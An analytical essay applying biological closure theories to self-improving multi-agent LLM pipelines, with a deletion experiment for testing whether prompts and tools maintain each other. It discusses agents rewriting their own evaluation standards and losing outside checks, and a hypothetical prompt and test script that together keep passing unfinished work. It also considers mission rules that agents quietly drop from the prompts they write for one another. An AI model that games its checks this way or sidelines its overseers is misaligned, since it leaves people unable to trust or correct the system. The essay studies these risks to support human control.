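A loop can appear only among *types*, such as "the meta agent" and "the task agent", which keep their identity while their content changes. Researchers increasingly describe their systems this way. *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) describes the improver in recent designs as a lasting object that a system can represent, revise and pass on.

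Even among types, a hyperagent is not obviously closed. With M for the meta agent and K for the task agent, the experiments support two arrows:

M → M  M → K

The first is a self-loop, which doesn't count toward closure. K then has no outgoing arrow, M has no incoming one that counts, and the algorithm deletes both. STOP, an early self-improving program that Xie describes, has the same problem. It improves other programs and then receives its own code as input, but a program rewriting itself is only a self-loop, so it doesn't qualify as closure under this definition.

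A loop between two components would also require the task agent to help write the meta agent, and there are signs that it does. In one case, Zhang and colleagues found that a hyperagent had added code to detect when nearly all of its predictions were the same, a fault its own paper reviewers had shown. The bad reviewing prompt plausibly led to the detector, which would give an arrow from K to M. As in CoEvoSkills, the dependence would be direct only if testing and revision count as one process.

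Nobody has tested the arrow from K to M. One could do so by restoring a hyperagent to its state before the detector appeared, giving it a reviewer with balanced predictions and letting it revise itself twenty times. If the detector appeared just as often, the arrow would have no support in this case. Carrying over the task agent in the grading experiment can't test this, because the meta agent could not change there.

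Parts of the meta agent may also depend on each other. The meta agent reads the detector's warnings in its prompt before making its next edit, and that edit may change the detector. The memory and the code that uses it could shape each other in a similar way. These pairs are good candidates for mutual dependence, but the published comparisons replace whole meta agents and never one part at a time.

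### Does it matter that no version writes its own author?

Someone might object that a loop among types is only a way of speaking, because an agent always exists as a particular version, and no version ever contributes to the one that wrote it.

Hyperagents come in successive versions, but this is no argument against closure, because a cell's molecules also replace one another over time. An enzyme does not help make the ribosome that made it, but it may help make later ribosomes, which make later enzymes. If closure required a part to produce its own producer, cells would fail the test too. Montévil and Mossio treat the network as extended over time, so one molecule can take over from another without breaking the loop.

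However, the reply does not establish that hyperagents are closed, because types can easily form a loop without there being a closed whole. Rabbits produce rabbits, so the type "rabbit" depends on itself, and a male and a female type would each depend on the other. But a line of rabbits is not a larger animal. Each rabbit is closed because its heart, lungs and other organs keep one another going during its life. Descent from other rabbits is a different relation, which explains how the rabbit came to exist.

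Maintenance replaces a part of a system while the other parts remain, whereas reproduction creates a complete new system alongside the old one. Hyperagents with an archive reproduce, because the child is a separate program and the parent stays in the archive unchanged, available for selection again. Deleting the child would not affect the parent, just as the agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* don't depend on their descendants.

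The older theory of self-reproducing machines fits this arrangement well. Ren and colleagues trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who distinguished between a mechanism that builds and a description that the machine can copy and vary. A hyperagent's source code is the description, and the running program is the builder. The meta agent edits a copy of the description, and the harness starts the result as a new builder. Von Neumann's scheme explains how one machine can produce another, possibly more complex one, but it leaves open whether the parts of either machine maintain one another.

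If the system keeps earlier versions of the meta agent, an engineer can undo a bad edit by deleting the affected branch and continuing from an agent that predates it. If each new version overwrites the last, the engineer has no clean version to return to unless someone has kept a backup.

### Rewriters that change in place

In the comparison version of hyperagents without an archive, each new hyperagent replaces its predecessor, so the meta agent is a lasting slot of the kind that closure needs. This arrangement looks the most like maintenance, but it is one of the weakest versions in the experiment, with medians of 0.0 and 0.116. The Darwin Gödel Machine also did worse when it kept only the latest working agent. It reached 23.0% on SWE-bench Verified instead of 50.0%, and it did not improve at all on the Polyglot sample. The likely reason is that one poor edit makes every later edit harder.

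*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) combines the two arrangements in a system that plays text-based games. The system has three layers, all running on the same frozen model. A task harness plays the game, an "evolver" rewrites the harness, and a "meta-evolver" rewrites the evolver's strategy. The system archives the harnesses, and the meta-evolver rewrites the strategy in place after each of five rounds. The meta-evolver's procedure never changes.

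Let H be the harness, Σ the evolver's strategy and F the fixed procedure at the top. F helps to write Σ, and Σ helps to write H. The question is whether anything returns from H to Σ. In a survival game called Crafter, harnesses improved when they displayed information that the game had left implicit, such as what the player was carrying. The meta-evolver then added a general rule to the strategy, to prefer structured descriptions of the game over raw observations. This suggests a loop with a fixed text above it:

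F → Σ ⇄ H

The arrow from Σ to H has some experimental support. Average progress in the game TextWorld was 65.0% with the meta-evolver on, against 46.0% with the original strategy throughout. It was also higher in Crafter (44.6% against 36.4%) and in two other games. But the two versions did about equally well on held-out puzzles from another game. Zhou also followed a single line of development in each run, so luck may account for part of the gap. The evidence for the arrow from H to Σ comes from reading the records of two runs, one in Crafter and one on a set of these puzzles. In the puzzle run, the harnesses developed so that the model chose a target and ordinary code found the path, and the meta-evolver wrote that division of labour into the strategy.

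*RSIFlow* (2026) has a similar structure without a separate third layer. Its meta agent revises the task agent, observes how well the revisions worked and refines its own harness, while its language model stays fixed. Each harness consists of actions, skills and a planning procedure. If experience with the task agent changes the meta agent's planning, and the new planning changes the task agent, the two harnesses shape each other over successive rounds. Testing this would require letting the meta agent refine itself with and without access to the task agent's results, then comparing the two resulting planning procedures.

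## What the designer still fixes, and whether that rules out closure

In Zhou's game-playing system, a strategy and a harness may reshape each other, but the procedure that revises the strategy never changes. Hyperagents can edit nearly all of their own code, but not the evaluator that scores them or the model they run on. Someone outside the loop supplied these parts, which might seem to rule out closure. Whether it does depends on which of four things the designer is doing:

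1. starting the system, by writing its first prompts and code
2. supplying the model and the harness
3. setting the standard that decides which of the agents' products the system keeps
4. staying able to rewrite any part of the system or stop it

One person often does all four, but a person or company can do one without the others. A company that sells access to a language model supplies it to thousands of pipelines without starting any of them, and a programmer can start a pipeline and never look at it again.

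### Whether a loop can hang from a fixed link

In version C of the earlier six-component example, the planner's prompt P, the tool T and the worker's prompt W help write one another, and the designer's brief D helps write P.

One could argue that this is still a chain from the designer, because any rule in the worker's prompt can be traced back to the designer's brief, and a different brief would have led to different prompts and tools. On this view, the agents only elaborate what the designer asked for. The opposing view is that a loop can depend on something fixed outside it. Outside things always act on a closed system, so closure depends on whether P, T and W also act on one another.

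The definition of closure supports the opposing view. Montévil and Mossio write that closure always holds relative to boundary conditions that include several external, independent constraints, such as C5 in their diagram. The brief is in the same position as C5. Each member of a closed set must depend on another member, but the definition allows it to depend on things outside the set too. P needs only one relevant aspect that depends directly on T or W, and the brief could account for all the others.

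Tracing a system's origins doesn't show that it is a chain, because we can trace every cell's enzymes back to its parent cell in the same way.

But the chain view is right about one kind of case. If the brief settles so much that the tool makes no difference to the prompt, the arrow from T to P disappears. Suppose a tester repeats the earlier date-rule experiment, with and without the test script, under two different briefs:

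| Brief | With the script | Without the script | Effect of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions date errors | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.05 |
| doesn't mention them | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.65 |

For this rule, the prompt depends on the script only under the second brief. If nothing else in the prompt depends on the script, the designer can turn the loop into a chain by writing a more detailed brief.

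### Starting the system

Many loops can't start by themselves. Hordijk gives the example of two molecules that each catalyse the reaction that makes the other. One of the reactions first has to happen without its catalyst, which may take a long time. *Self-sustaining autocatalytic networks within open-ended reaction systems* (2015) describes a more extreme case, a network that could persist once it existed but could never form from the molecules its surroundings supply.

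A prompt and a script that write each other are in a similar position, except that waiting won't produce the first version. No agent runs when there is no prompt or code, so someone has to write that version. If later versions replace it, it soon stops taking part in the writing, and then it isn't even an external constraint. A system that someone had to start can therefore still have closure.

Some starting texts, though, can be used again. AOrchestra reuses the researchers' templates for each new task, and the archive in Hyperagents keeps the first agent available as a parent. Such texts continue to act on the system from outside, as the brief does.

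The difference matters to an engineer who wants to correct a fault at its source, because editing the brief has an effect only if some agent still reads it. The engineer can test this by deleting the brief after a few rounds and checking whether later revisions differ.

### Three tests for a pipeline with a frozen model

The agents use the frozen model whenever they write, but no agent in the pipeline makes it. The same is true of any part of the harness that the agents can't edit. Three related tests differ in how they treat such parts.

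The test for an autocatalytic set, also called a RAF, is the easiest to pass. Every reaction in the set needs at least one catalyst and all its reactants, and each of these must be either supplied by the surroundings (the "food") or built by the set from that food. To apply the test to a pipeline, we can treat each act of writing as a reaction. The task data are the reactants, the model and the existing prompts and tools are the catalysts, and everything the designer supplies is food.

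Version A of the example is a plain chain from the brief to the report template R. All four acts of writing pass the test, because the model is food and catalyses each of them. They pass even if each needs both a model and a text, because the brief is there from the start and an agent can write P, then T and W, and finally R.

*Minimality in Reflexive and Stoichiometric Autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result that explains why this is so easy. If a set of reactions can build all its reactants from the food, it can be made a RAF by assigning catalysts in infinitely many ways. Each reaction needs only one catalyst that is food or is built from it.

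The test is still informative in chemistry, where catalysts can be rare. In one simulation, a non-food molecule had a 0.25% chance of catalysing any given reaction. But in a pipeline that runs on a language model, the model helps write everything, so the pipeline passes automatically.

Vieira and Gabora (2026), in *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, apply autocatalytic sets to the representations inside AI systems. In their account, food includes prompts and what a model has learned from its training data, and "constraint closure" means containing a RAF. This definition is much weaker than Montévil and Mossio's, and version A would satisfy it.

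Vieira and Gabora conclude that current AI systems show only limited, task-bound organisation without persistent closure. In their account, a prompt sets off a self-reinforcing process that serves the user's goals and doesn't last beyond its context. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends on whether the process persists and whose goals it serves, and their formal definition includes neither criterion. They propose running the RAF algorithm on candidate systems as a next step.

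Rosen's test, closure to efficient causation, is the strictest of the three. The parts of an organism wear out, so something must replace them, and something must replace whatever does the replacing. Rosen avoided an endless series of repairers by having the components produce one another in a loop. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) describes the loop this way: metabolism makes a product, the product makes the repair component, and the repair component makes the machinery of metabolism. The paper argues that this loop has to be a separate assumption, although Rosen suggested that it follows from the structure of a system with metabolism and repair. The same caution applies to agents, because a system may have a component that rewrites prompts without having one that rewrites that component.

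In Montévil and Mossio's wording, a system is closed to efficient causation if and only if it produces every component that acts as an efficient cause *within* it. The model is an efficient cause of every text the agents write, so the result depends on whether the model counts as inside the system. The three tests give these results:

| Test | Version A, a chain | Version C, with a loop |
|---|---|---|
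| Autocatalytic set | passes | passes |
| Closure of constraints | fails | passes (P, T and W) |
| Rosen's closure, model and brief outside | fails | passes (P, T and W) |
| Rosen's closure, model inside | fails | fails |

It seems odd to call the model part of any one pipeline, since it may serve many at once and none of them changes it. But without a model, the prompts and tools do nothing. The model's nearest counterpart in a cell is the ribosome, which helps make every protein, and a cell makes its own ribosomes.

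López-Díaz and Gershenson describe Rosen's condition in two ways. One is close to Montévil and Mossio's wording. In the other, the system must generate or maintain the efficient causes it *requires*. A pipeline requires its model wherever we draw the system's boundary, so no pipeline with a frozen model is closed by this wording.

Such a pipeline could be described the way they describe viruses. A virus doesn't regenerate all the constraints it needs on its own, so they don't count it as autonomous, but it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host. Prompts and tools that rewrite one another on a borrowed model are in much the same position.

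Even so, López-Díaz and Gershenson treat Rosen's closure and closure of constraints as describing the same property, but only for the class of systems they consider, and they note that models of closure differ in detail. For a cell, which makes its own enzymes and ribosomes, the two tests should give the same result. For version C they can give different results, so anyone who calls a pipeline closed should say which test it passed.

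According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, Rosen's systems appear to be identical to autocatalytic sets that have no catalysts in their food, except for one additional property, "organisational invariance". No concrete chemical example of that property seems to exist. The easiest and strictest tests therefore differ mainly in whether supplied components may act as catalysts. Closure of constraints lies between them, because it allows the model to act on every member but requires each member to depend on another member as well.

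This does not rule out software passing Rosen's test. López-Díaz and Gershenson consider closure possible in any material. They write that present machines still get their repair and goals mostly from outside, and they treat this as a fact about current design. A pipeline that retrained its own model would give the model an incoming arrow. But the pipeline's chips would still come from a factory, so we would again have to decide what counts as inside.

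### Whether closure is too easy to pass

Closure of constraints may include too many systems because it tolerates so much outside help. In *Against Organizational Functions* (2017), the philosopher Justin Garson makes a similar objection to a theory built on closure. In that theory, a part of a system has a function if what it does helps maintain the system and thereby the part itself. A heart, for example, circulates the blood that keeps the heart's own cells alive.

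Garson starts with an older counterexample, in which a hose in a laboratory leaks a gas that knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but knocking them out is not its function.

Defenders of the theory responded by requiring different parts to make different contributions. This probably excludes simple cases such as candle flames, but Garson argues that it doesn't exclude panic disorder. People with the disorder watch for unusual bodily sensations and misread them as signs of catastrophe, which brings on an attack. The attack reinforces their watchfulness and their false beliefs, and they then avoid situations that could correct those beliefs. These parts differ and sustain one another, yet it seems wrong to say that a panic attack has the function of making someone watchful.

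Montévil and Mossio can reply that only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints counts as closed. A panic disorder exists inside a body, so it would not count as closed on its own. Garson considers a similar reply, which would restrict functions to parts that help the whole organism. He objects that this makes the theory less general than its defenders wanted, since they had also applied it to ecosystems.

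Neither reply helps with a pipeline that isn't part of a larger closed system. Suppose a test script wrongly accepts unfinished work, and the planner's prompt includes an instruction to trust the script. Because the script's results are clean, the planner keeps that instruction whenever it revises its prompt. Because it follows the instruction, it keeps the script lenient whenever it revises the script. The prompt and the script each affect how the planner rewrites the other, so they pass the test for closure even though they maintain a fault.

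Treating the two as a unit is useful because an engineer who repairs only one may see the fault return. Claiming that the leniency has a function, or that accepting unfinished work is the pipeline's own goal, would be much harder to defend. Garson's objection therefore counts more against Mossio and Bich's view that closed systems have goals and functions of their own than against using closure to decide what belongs together. Garson even suggests that the theory could serve as an account of biological autonomy or individuality.

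Rider (2025), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson misunderstands what kind of theory closure is. Rider takes it to be a general model from which researchers build more specific ones, not a definition of life or function that counterexamples would refute. A general model has to simplify, so it will fit some odd cases. Rider thinks we should judge it by how well it guides research, and gives the example of a model of breast tissue in which cells and the material around them constrain each other.

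This is a good defence of closure as a tool for biologists. It is less help to someone who wants a yes-or-no answer about a pipeline and so uses closure as a definition. But Rider's standard can still apply if closure predicts something an engineer can check. In the example above, closure predicts that the leniency may return if the engineer corrects the script and leaves the prompt alone. If the leniency never returns over many trials, the supposed loop explains little about the fault.

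### Setting the standard

An evaluator that the designer has fixed is another external constraint. It acts on the process that produces each new version of a prompt or tool, because it determines which version the system keeps.

A fixed standard doesn't rule out closure, even though the evaluator acts after an agent has finished writing. Closure requires direct dependence in only one relevant aspect of a text, and different aspects can depend on different things. For example, the amount of an enzyme depends directly on messenger RNA, but its shape does not. Similarly, the wording of a new rule depends directly on the prompt that guided its writer, while the rule's presence in the stored file depends directly on the evaluator.

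If the agents could also rewrite the standard, it could join the closed set. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* that this can remove a check the system needs, even though it may look like progress towards autonomy. They discuss agents that carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper.

They use *workflow closure* to mean that a system completes this whole cycle without human intervention and relies on its own evaluation signals. *Scientific closure* is their term for results that remain subject to checks by people and tests outside the system. This requires several objectives that can't be combined into one score, independent validation, and a way for other researchers to challenge and reuse the results. Neither term means closure of constraints. A plain chain of agents can have workflow closure if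 its last agent reviews the others' work.

Wang and colleagues audited 21 systems and rated how far each had replaced these three requirements with something internal. They found a strong form of the problem in most of them:

| What the system does | Systems with the strong form |
|---|---|
| lets a single score decide what to keep | 17 of 21 |
| relies on evaluators that aren't independent of it | 15 of 21 |
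| ends in a score or paper, with no lasting route for outside criticism | 19 of 21 |

The other systems had weaker forms of the three problems, and none had fully solved any of them. These figures depend on categories that Wang and colleagues devised themselves, and they note that their selection doesn't show how common the problems are in general. The audit also didn't measure whether the systems with strong ratings produced more false results, so it is better evidence of how researchers build these systems than of how much harm the designs cause.

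The audit also shows that a fixed standard is not necessarily independent. It counts a benchmark as an internal evaluator if the system can use it as a standing gatekeeper and optimise against it, even when the designer chose the benchmark and no agent can edit it. The fixed meta agent of Hu and colleagues is an example, and its design is rated strong in all three rows. The evaluator in Hyperagents, which also scores agents on benchmark tasks, would probably count as internal too.

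An agent can even write its own standard without creating a loop. In goal-md, one of the audited systems, a person describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent turns it into a scoring function before optimisation begins. The function determines which changes the system keeps. This is a chain from the person's goal to the scoring function to the resulting work. It would contain a loop only if the results led the agent to revise the function.

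So a system can lose its outside check without becoming closed, and it can be closed and still keep the check if its prompts and tools produce one another while something independent determines which versions survive. Wang and colleagues describe systems with such checks, though they don't examine whether the agents' texts form loops. In Robin, a drug-discovery system, a molecule counts as validated only after a laboratory test confirms it. CRISPR-GPT, which helps design gene-editing experiments, requires an expert's approval at critical points.

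Wang and colleagues consider the objection that outside validation is too slow and expensive. They reply that it is needed only where a claim gains scientific standing, not at every iteration.

Another objection is that a group of different models could check one another. Wang and colleagues agree that this can reduce errors, but caution that models that learned from overlapping data or competed on the same benchmarks may share blind spots. They would accept an artificial validator if someone demonstrated its independence. They recommend letting agents carry out the research while keeping the final check on its validity outside the system. In terms of closure, this deliberately keeps at least one constraint external.

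### How much to leave to the agents

Designers also have to decide how much of the agents' organisation to fix. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising groups of 4 to 256 agents, using eight models and more than 25,000 task runs. Four of them differ in who chooses the agents' roles:

- **Coordinator:** one agent assigns roles to all the others, who then work at the same time.
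- **Sequential:** the agents work in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses a role or decides not to take part.
- **Broadcast:** all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make their final choices.
- **Shared:** all the agents choose at the same time, with access only to a record of roles from earlier tasks.

Another language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness. The score is the total divided by 16, so the lowest possible score is 0.25.

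| Protocol | 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

In the first experiment, the sequential arrangement scored 0.724, 44% more than the shared arrangement, which was the freest and scored 0.503. In the second, the sequential arrangement scored 0.875, 14% more than the coordinator. Scores from the two experiments can't be compared fairly because the second used a different model and twice as many agents, and left out the hardest tasks.

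Dochkina concludes that agents do best with a little fixed structure and a free choice of roles. However, the fixed order in the sequential arrangement may help mainly because it lets each agent see what the others have already done. In the shared arrangement, agents often duplicate one another's roles. All the tasks were synthetic, and no people rated the solutions.

Whether free choice helps also seems to depend on the model. In a separate test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when agents chose their own roles than when the roles were fixed (0.594 against 0.574). GLM-5 did worse when agents chose (0.519 against 0.574).

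These results are about coordination, not about agents that write one another's standing instructions. A role lasts for one task, and groups of eight agents came up with 5,006 different role names. The shared record of past roles may affect later choices, but none of the four arrangements lets agents rewrite the protocol or the mission. A high score for the sequential arrangement therefore doesn't show whether a closed loop would work well.

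Dochkina's proposal for governing such systems is closer to the question of closure. It divides the rules into three rings:

| Ring | Contents | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mission, values, an agent's right not to take part | people only |
| 2 | metrics, governance, audits | the system proposes changes and people approve them |
| 3 | coordination settings, such as batch sizes and thresholds | the system, after testing alternatives |

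Nobody had tested this as a working system when Dochkina proposed it. In a dependence graph, the first ring would be external, because no arrow could run from the agents to it. The third ring could contain a closed loop if its settings helped to determine one another. The second ring is mixed. If people approve or reject a proposed metric without editing it, its wording comes directly from the agents, but the people decide whether it enters the rules.

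Wang and colleagues' argument applies most to this second ring. A person who approves a metric is an outside check only if they can judge it independently. If their only evidence is the system's own report of how well the metric works, their approval adds little.

### Rewriting and stopping the system

A constraint has to change the outcome of a process, so the ability to stop a pipeline isn't a constraint if nobody uses it. If the agents behave differently because their prompt mentions that a person may stop them, the constraint is the sentence in the prompt. Likewise, a bacterium that an antibiotic could kill is as closed as one that resists it.

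A person who uses their ability to edit the agents' prompts can weaken or break the loop. Suppose a person edits the planner's prompt after each of the planner's own revisions. Because these external edits come last, any rule the person rewrites no longer depends directly on the agents' tools. If the person replaces the whole prompt every time, the arrow from the tool to the prompt disappears, and so does the loop. An occasional correction leaves most of the dependence in place.

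Closure therefore doesn't put a system beyond human control, although it can make control harder. In the example of the lenient test script, a person can edit as freely as in a chain but has to edit both texts.

Whoever supplies the model can stop the agents from writing anything by withdrawing it, unless the agents can switch to another model. This is true whether their texts form a chain or a loop.

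A protected mission statement like the one in Dochkina's first ring is a weaker form of control. Protection stops the agents from editing the statement, but it doesn't ensure that they follow it. If the agents gradually leave it out of the prompts they write for one another and the harness doesn't put it back, the statement no longer affects the system, even though it remains as people wrote it.

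## Whether the written parts need one another to last

A prompt, a mission statement or any other text in a pipeline can stay on a disk unchanged for years, even if no agent reads or rewrites it. A cell, by contrast, soon loses any enzyme it doesn't replace, so the parts that make enzymes have to keep making them.

Producing a part once therefore doesn't amount to maintaining it. A planner's prompt and a test script that helped to write each other last month satisfy Montévil and Mossio's formal definition of dependence. But they introduce that definition for constraints that degrade and need to be replaced or repaired. If the prompt and the script would both last without any more writing, they are not the kind of case the definition was meant for.

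A cell falls apart when it stops working, but someone can switch a pipeline off for a year and restart it from its files. In *From Text to Life*, a comparison of language models with artificial life, Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) point out that a language model lies dormant until something calls it.

### What wears out in a pipeline

Stored files decay physically when disks fail, but storage systems keep spare copies and operators replace the disks, so agents have no part in that repair. Most of the losses that agents could repair happen when a text disappears at the end of its task or goes out of date because something around it changes.

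| Part | How it stops working | Who restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent and its instructions | the task ends | the parent agent, by writing new ones |
| Text in the context window | the window fills up | the harness, or an agent that copied the text |
| Tool | an outside interface changes | an agent that notices, otherwise an operator |
| Notes and skills | the facts or the other texts change | agents that revise them, otherwise an operator |

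Subagents are replaced most often, and agents do all the replacing. But a subagent's single-use instructions don't help to write its parent's prompt, so the two don't form a loop in which each helps produce the other.

Text in the context window is also short-lived. According to Nisioti and colleagues, a model can behave inconsistently once its input exceeds the window. In Li and colleagues' long university simulation, the instructions eventually disappeared when each agent had to maintain them by copying them into the next agent's prompt, but not when the harness maintained them by passing on the original text.

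A tool can break without any change to its code. Suppose a script reads ticket prices from an airline's website, and the airline renames the field "price" to "fare". If the script stops with an error, an agent that can edit it will probably fix it. If the script instead returns an empty list, the agent may keep concluding for weeks that there are no flights.

Measurements of how often agent-written tools break in this way are hard to find. In the nearest experiment, Weng and colleagues put a bug into an agent's code and left the agents to repair it. Because the researchers caused the damage themselves, the result measures repair, not how often such damage arises on its own.

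Notes and skills go stale in a similar way. A note to run only half the tests because the full set takes forty minutes stays in the file after someone has made the tests faster. In *MetaClaw* (2026), agents turn failures into new skills, such as a rule to verify a file path before reading the file. Each generation of the skill library contains everything in the one before. The paper presents this accumulation as an advantage over systems that discard what they learn after each task. But a library that only grows also keeps rules that have become wrong.

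Agents can also repair skills. In *SkillEvolver* (2026), one agent writes a skill, starts several other agents to try it, and revises it based on what they did or failed to do. If a revision fails an audit, the agent patches it again. All this happens before the skill goes into use, so someone has to start the process again if the skill degrades later.

It is less certain how well agents do such repairs. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which models alternated between doing a task and revising their own skill. They could see a record of the attempt and feedback from a verifier, a program that checks the result. Over five rounds, revision helped little, and the scores were unstable. When the models had a *meta-skill*, a text explaining what to revise and how, every model scored higher after the fifth round than it did without one. So the agents revised their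 own skills, but they did it well only with guidance that was not revised during the rounds.

### Slow and fast dependence

Montévil and Mossio distinguish two kinds of dependence between a constraint and the one that produces it. In *slow dependence*, the producing constraint acts on a slower process than the produced constraint does, and in *fast dependence* it acts on a faster one. Their example of fast dependence is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that steers the mineralisation of bone, because cells make the enzyme much faster than bone mineralises.

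They hold that closure must include both kinds. The reason is simple arithmetic. In the ring from their diagram, C4 helps to produce C3, C3 helps to produce C2, and C2 helps to produce C4. Let τ2, τ3 and τ4 be the time scales on which the three act, and subtract the producer's time scale from that of each product:

(τ3 − τ4) + (τ2 − τ3) + (τ4 − τ2) = 0

A positive difference means fast dependence and a negative one means slow dependence. Since the differences around any loop add up to zero, a loop whose members act at different speeds must contain at least one of each. The requirement therefore excludes only loops whose members all act at the same speed.

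A pipeline can easily meet this condition. Suppose a planner's prompt P governs runs of ten minutes each. A tool T collects the failures from a day of runs and sorts them into a report, which the planner uses to rewrite P every night. The planner wrote T in one ten-minute run, and T has now been in use for six weeks.

| Part | Length of the process it steers | Length of the process that produces it | Difference | Kind of dependence |
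|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 minutes | 1,440 minutes | −1,430 | slow |
| T | 1,440 minutes | 10 minutes | +1,430 | fast |

The six weeks don't appear in the table because a time scale is not a lifetime. In Montévil and Mossio's example, the enzyme lactase digests lactose in a bacterium. The supply of lactose may go on indefinitely, but the relevant time scale is how long the enzyme takes to digest a given amount.

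T has a long time scale because it collects results all day, and it must stay unchanged for that whole day to count as a constraint. Having the planner rewrite P once a day is not enough to give T that time scale. If T only checked the new prompt during a five-minute rewrite, the process it steered would last five minutes, however rarely it happened.

A pipeline can therefore have the same pattern of slow and fast dependence as an organism without any of its parts maintaining another. Montévil and Mossio note that when a slow constraint depends on a faster process, the faster process has to remain active and stable. Enzymes break down, so cells must keep making alkaline phosphatase for as long as the bone needs it. The planner, by contrast, needed only one run to produce a tool that has lasted six weeks.

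### A slow loop over a fast one

In one recent system, agents do rewrite a slow-changing text because a faster-changing one has moved on. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, describe five agents that improve a skill for answering questions. Each follows its own file of instructions:

- **The Analyzer** diagnoses a failure.
- **The Retriever** looks up earlier attempts that might help.
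- **The Allocator** decides how many new versions to try.
- **The Proposer** drafts an edit for each version.
- **The Evolver** writes the edit into the skill and checks the result.

In the fast loop, the system tests the current skill, picks its worst answer and has the five agents write new versions of the skill. The slow loop runs after every second round of the fast one. It summarises how much the recent versions improved, presents this summary as if it were a failed task, and has the same five agents rewrite their own five files. All five agents run on one frozen model, Gemma-4 31B.

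The table shows accuracy on questions the system had not seen while improving the skill. OfficeQA and SealQA are question-answering benchmarks.

| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Handwritten skill, never revised | 36.1% | 29.4% |
| Fast loop only | 48.9% | 37.2% |
| Both loops | 55.3% | 45.3% |

Wang and colleagues credit the last gain to the slow loop. But the version with only the fast loop also tried just one edit per round and shared nothing between branches, so the slow loop may account for only part of that gain. On a third benchmark, ALFWorld, the model already succeeded 92.3% of the time without a skill, and the full system reached 94.2%.

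They also measured the effect of running the slow loop less often. Each case had three slow updates, so longer gaps meant more fast rounds in total.

| Fast rounds per slow update | Total fast rounds | OfficeQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 48.9% |
| 4 | 12 | 41.4% |
| 8 | 24 | 39.8% |

They attribute this to the instructions for revising going stale as the skill drifts away from them. If so, the wear is unusual because one text that the agents wrote wears out another, whereas the airline's website changed for reasons unrelated to the agents' writing. The agents also do the repair, though on a schedule that the researchers set.

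The evidence for staleness is weak, however. With one slow update for every two fast rounds, the system scored 55.3% after five rounds in the main experiment and 48.9% after six in this one. A 6.4-point gap between two similar set-ups suggests that much of the 9.1-point fall could be due to chance. The fall was also only 0.9 and 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks.

For the dependence graph, the slow loop is more interesting than the scores. The Proposer drafts changes to all five files, including the Evolver's, and the Evolver writes those changes into all five, including the Proposer's. With π for the Proposer's file and ε for the Evolver's, this suggests a loop:

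π ⇄ ε

This system is closer than a central optimizer to two agents that rewrite each other's instructions, although its two agents write every file jointly. But π and ε steer work that runs at about the same speed, so this pair alone may lack the combination of slow and fast dependence. The system's database also keeps each new set of files beside the old one, so the sets form a line of descent.

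### A deletion experiment

A tester can check whether one written part helps to maintain another by deleting one and seeing whether the rest of the system restores it. López-Díaz and Gershenson include a similar test in their procedure for detecting closure. They interrupt a constraint and check whether processes inside the system restore it, replace it or work around it. They consider a claim of closure weaker if the part was dispensable, the system can't regenerate it, or the experimenter or a host supplies it.

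For the planner's prompt P and the tool T, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Run the pipeline until its scores settle, then make sixty identical copies of it.
2. Delete T in twenty copies. In another twenty, delete T and replace the content of P with neutral text. In the last twenty, delete only a file that no agent uses.
3. Remove every backup of T.
4. Go on supplying tasks, electricity and the same model, but allow no human repairs.
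5. Wait for longer than the slowest rewriting cycle. For a prompt that the planner revises daily, this means at least several days.
6. Record whether anything does T's job again, and what happens to P and to the scores.

The second group is needed because the model, which resembles a host, might write a new T whatever the prompt contains, and so restore the tool without help from P. If T's job gets done again in 18 of 20 copies with P and in 5 of 20 without it, P's contribution is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The third group shows how much the scores vary when nothing important is missing.

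| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| T's job gets done again, mostly where P is intact | evidence that P helps to maintain T |
| T's job gets done again equally often without P | the model restores T and doesn't need P |
| T stays missing and the scores fall | the pipeline needs T but doesn't maintain it |
| T stays missing and nothing else changes | T was dispensable |

The job counts, not the wording. If the planner starts sorting the failures with ordinary commands, it has worked around the loss. The tester should also make sure that the deletion doesn't break anything else. If the harness crashes because its settings still list T, the crash isn't evidence for or against maintenance.

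This tests only one direction. To test the other, the tester has to damage P without removing it, for example by deleting half its rules. If P and T maintain each other, P should also get worse when the tester keeps T from returning. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect that disrupting an indispensable constraint will impair both the system's activity and the regeneration of its other constraints.

In most pipelines, P would probably stay the same after T disappeared. That would count against maintenance, even if T had shaped every earlier version of P, because P would need T in order to change but not in order to last. The tester could then introduce a new type of task that makes some of P's rules obsolete. If P adapts only in the copies that still have T, the two parts do need each other once conditions change.

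Backups can make a system appear to repair itself. MetaSkill-Evolve stores every version of its files in a database and, before each fast round, restores the chosen version regardless of what is on the disk. A tester who deleted a skill file from the disk would find it back in the next round, although no agent had rewritten it. An exact match with the old file would suggest a restored copy, because an agent writing a new one would probably word it differently. Copies may also survive in version histories, old transcripts and the designer's templates.

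But a repair can still count if it uses a stored copy. Cells rebuild enzymes from genes, which are stored copies too, and other enzymes repair the DNA. By the same reasoning, a database could belong to the closed set if the agents' prompts and tools helped to keep it in order, but a backup service that an operator runs every night is outside help.

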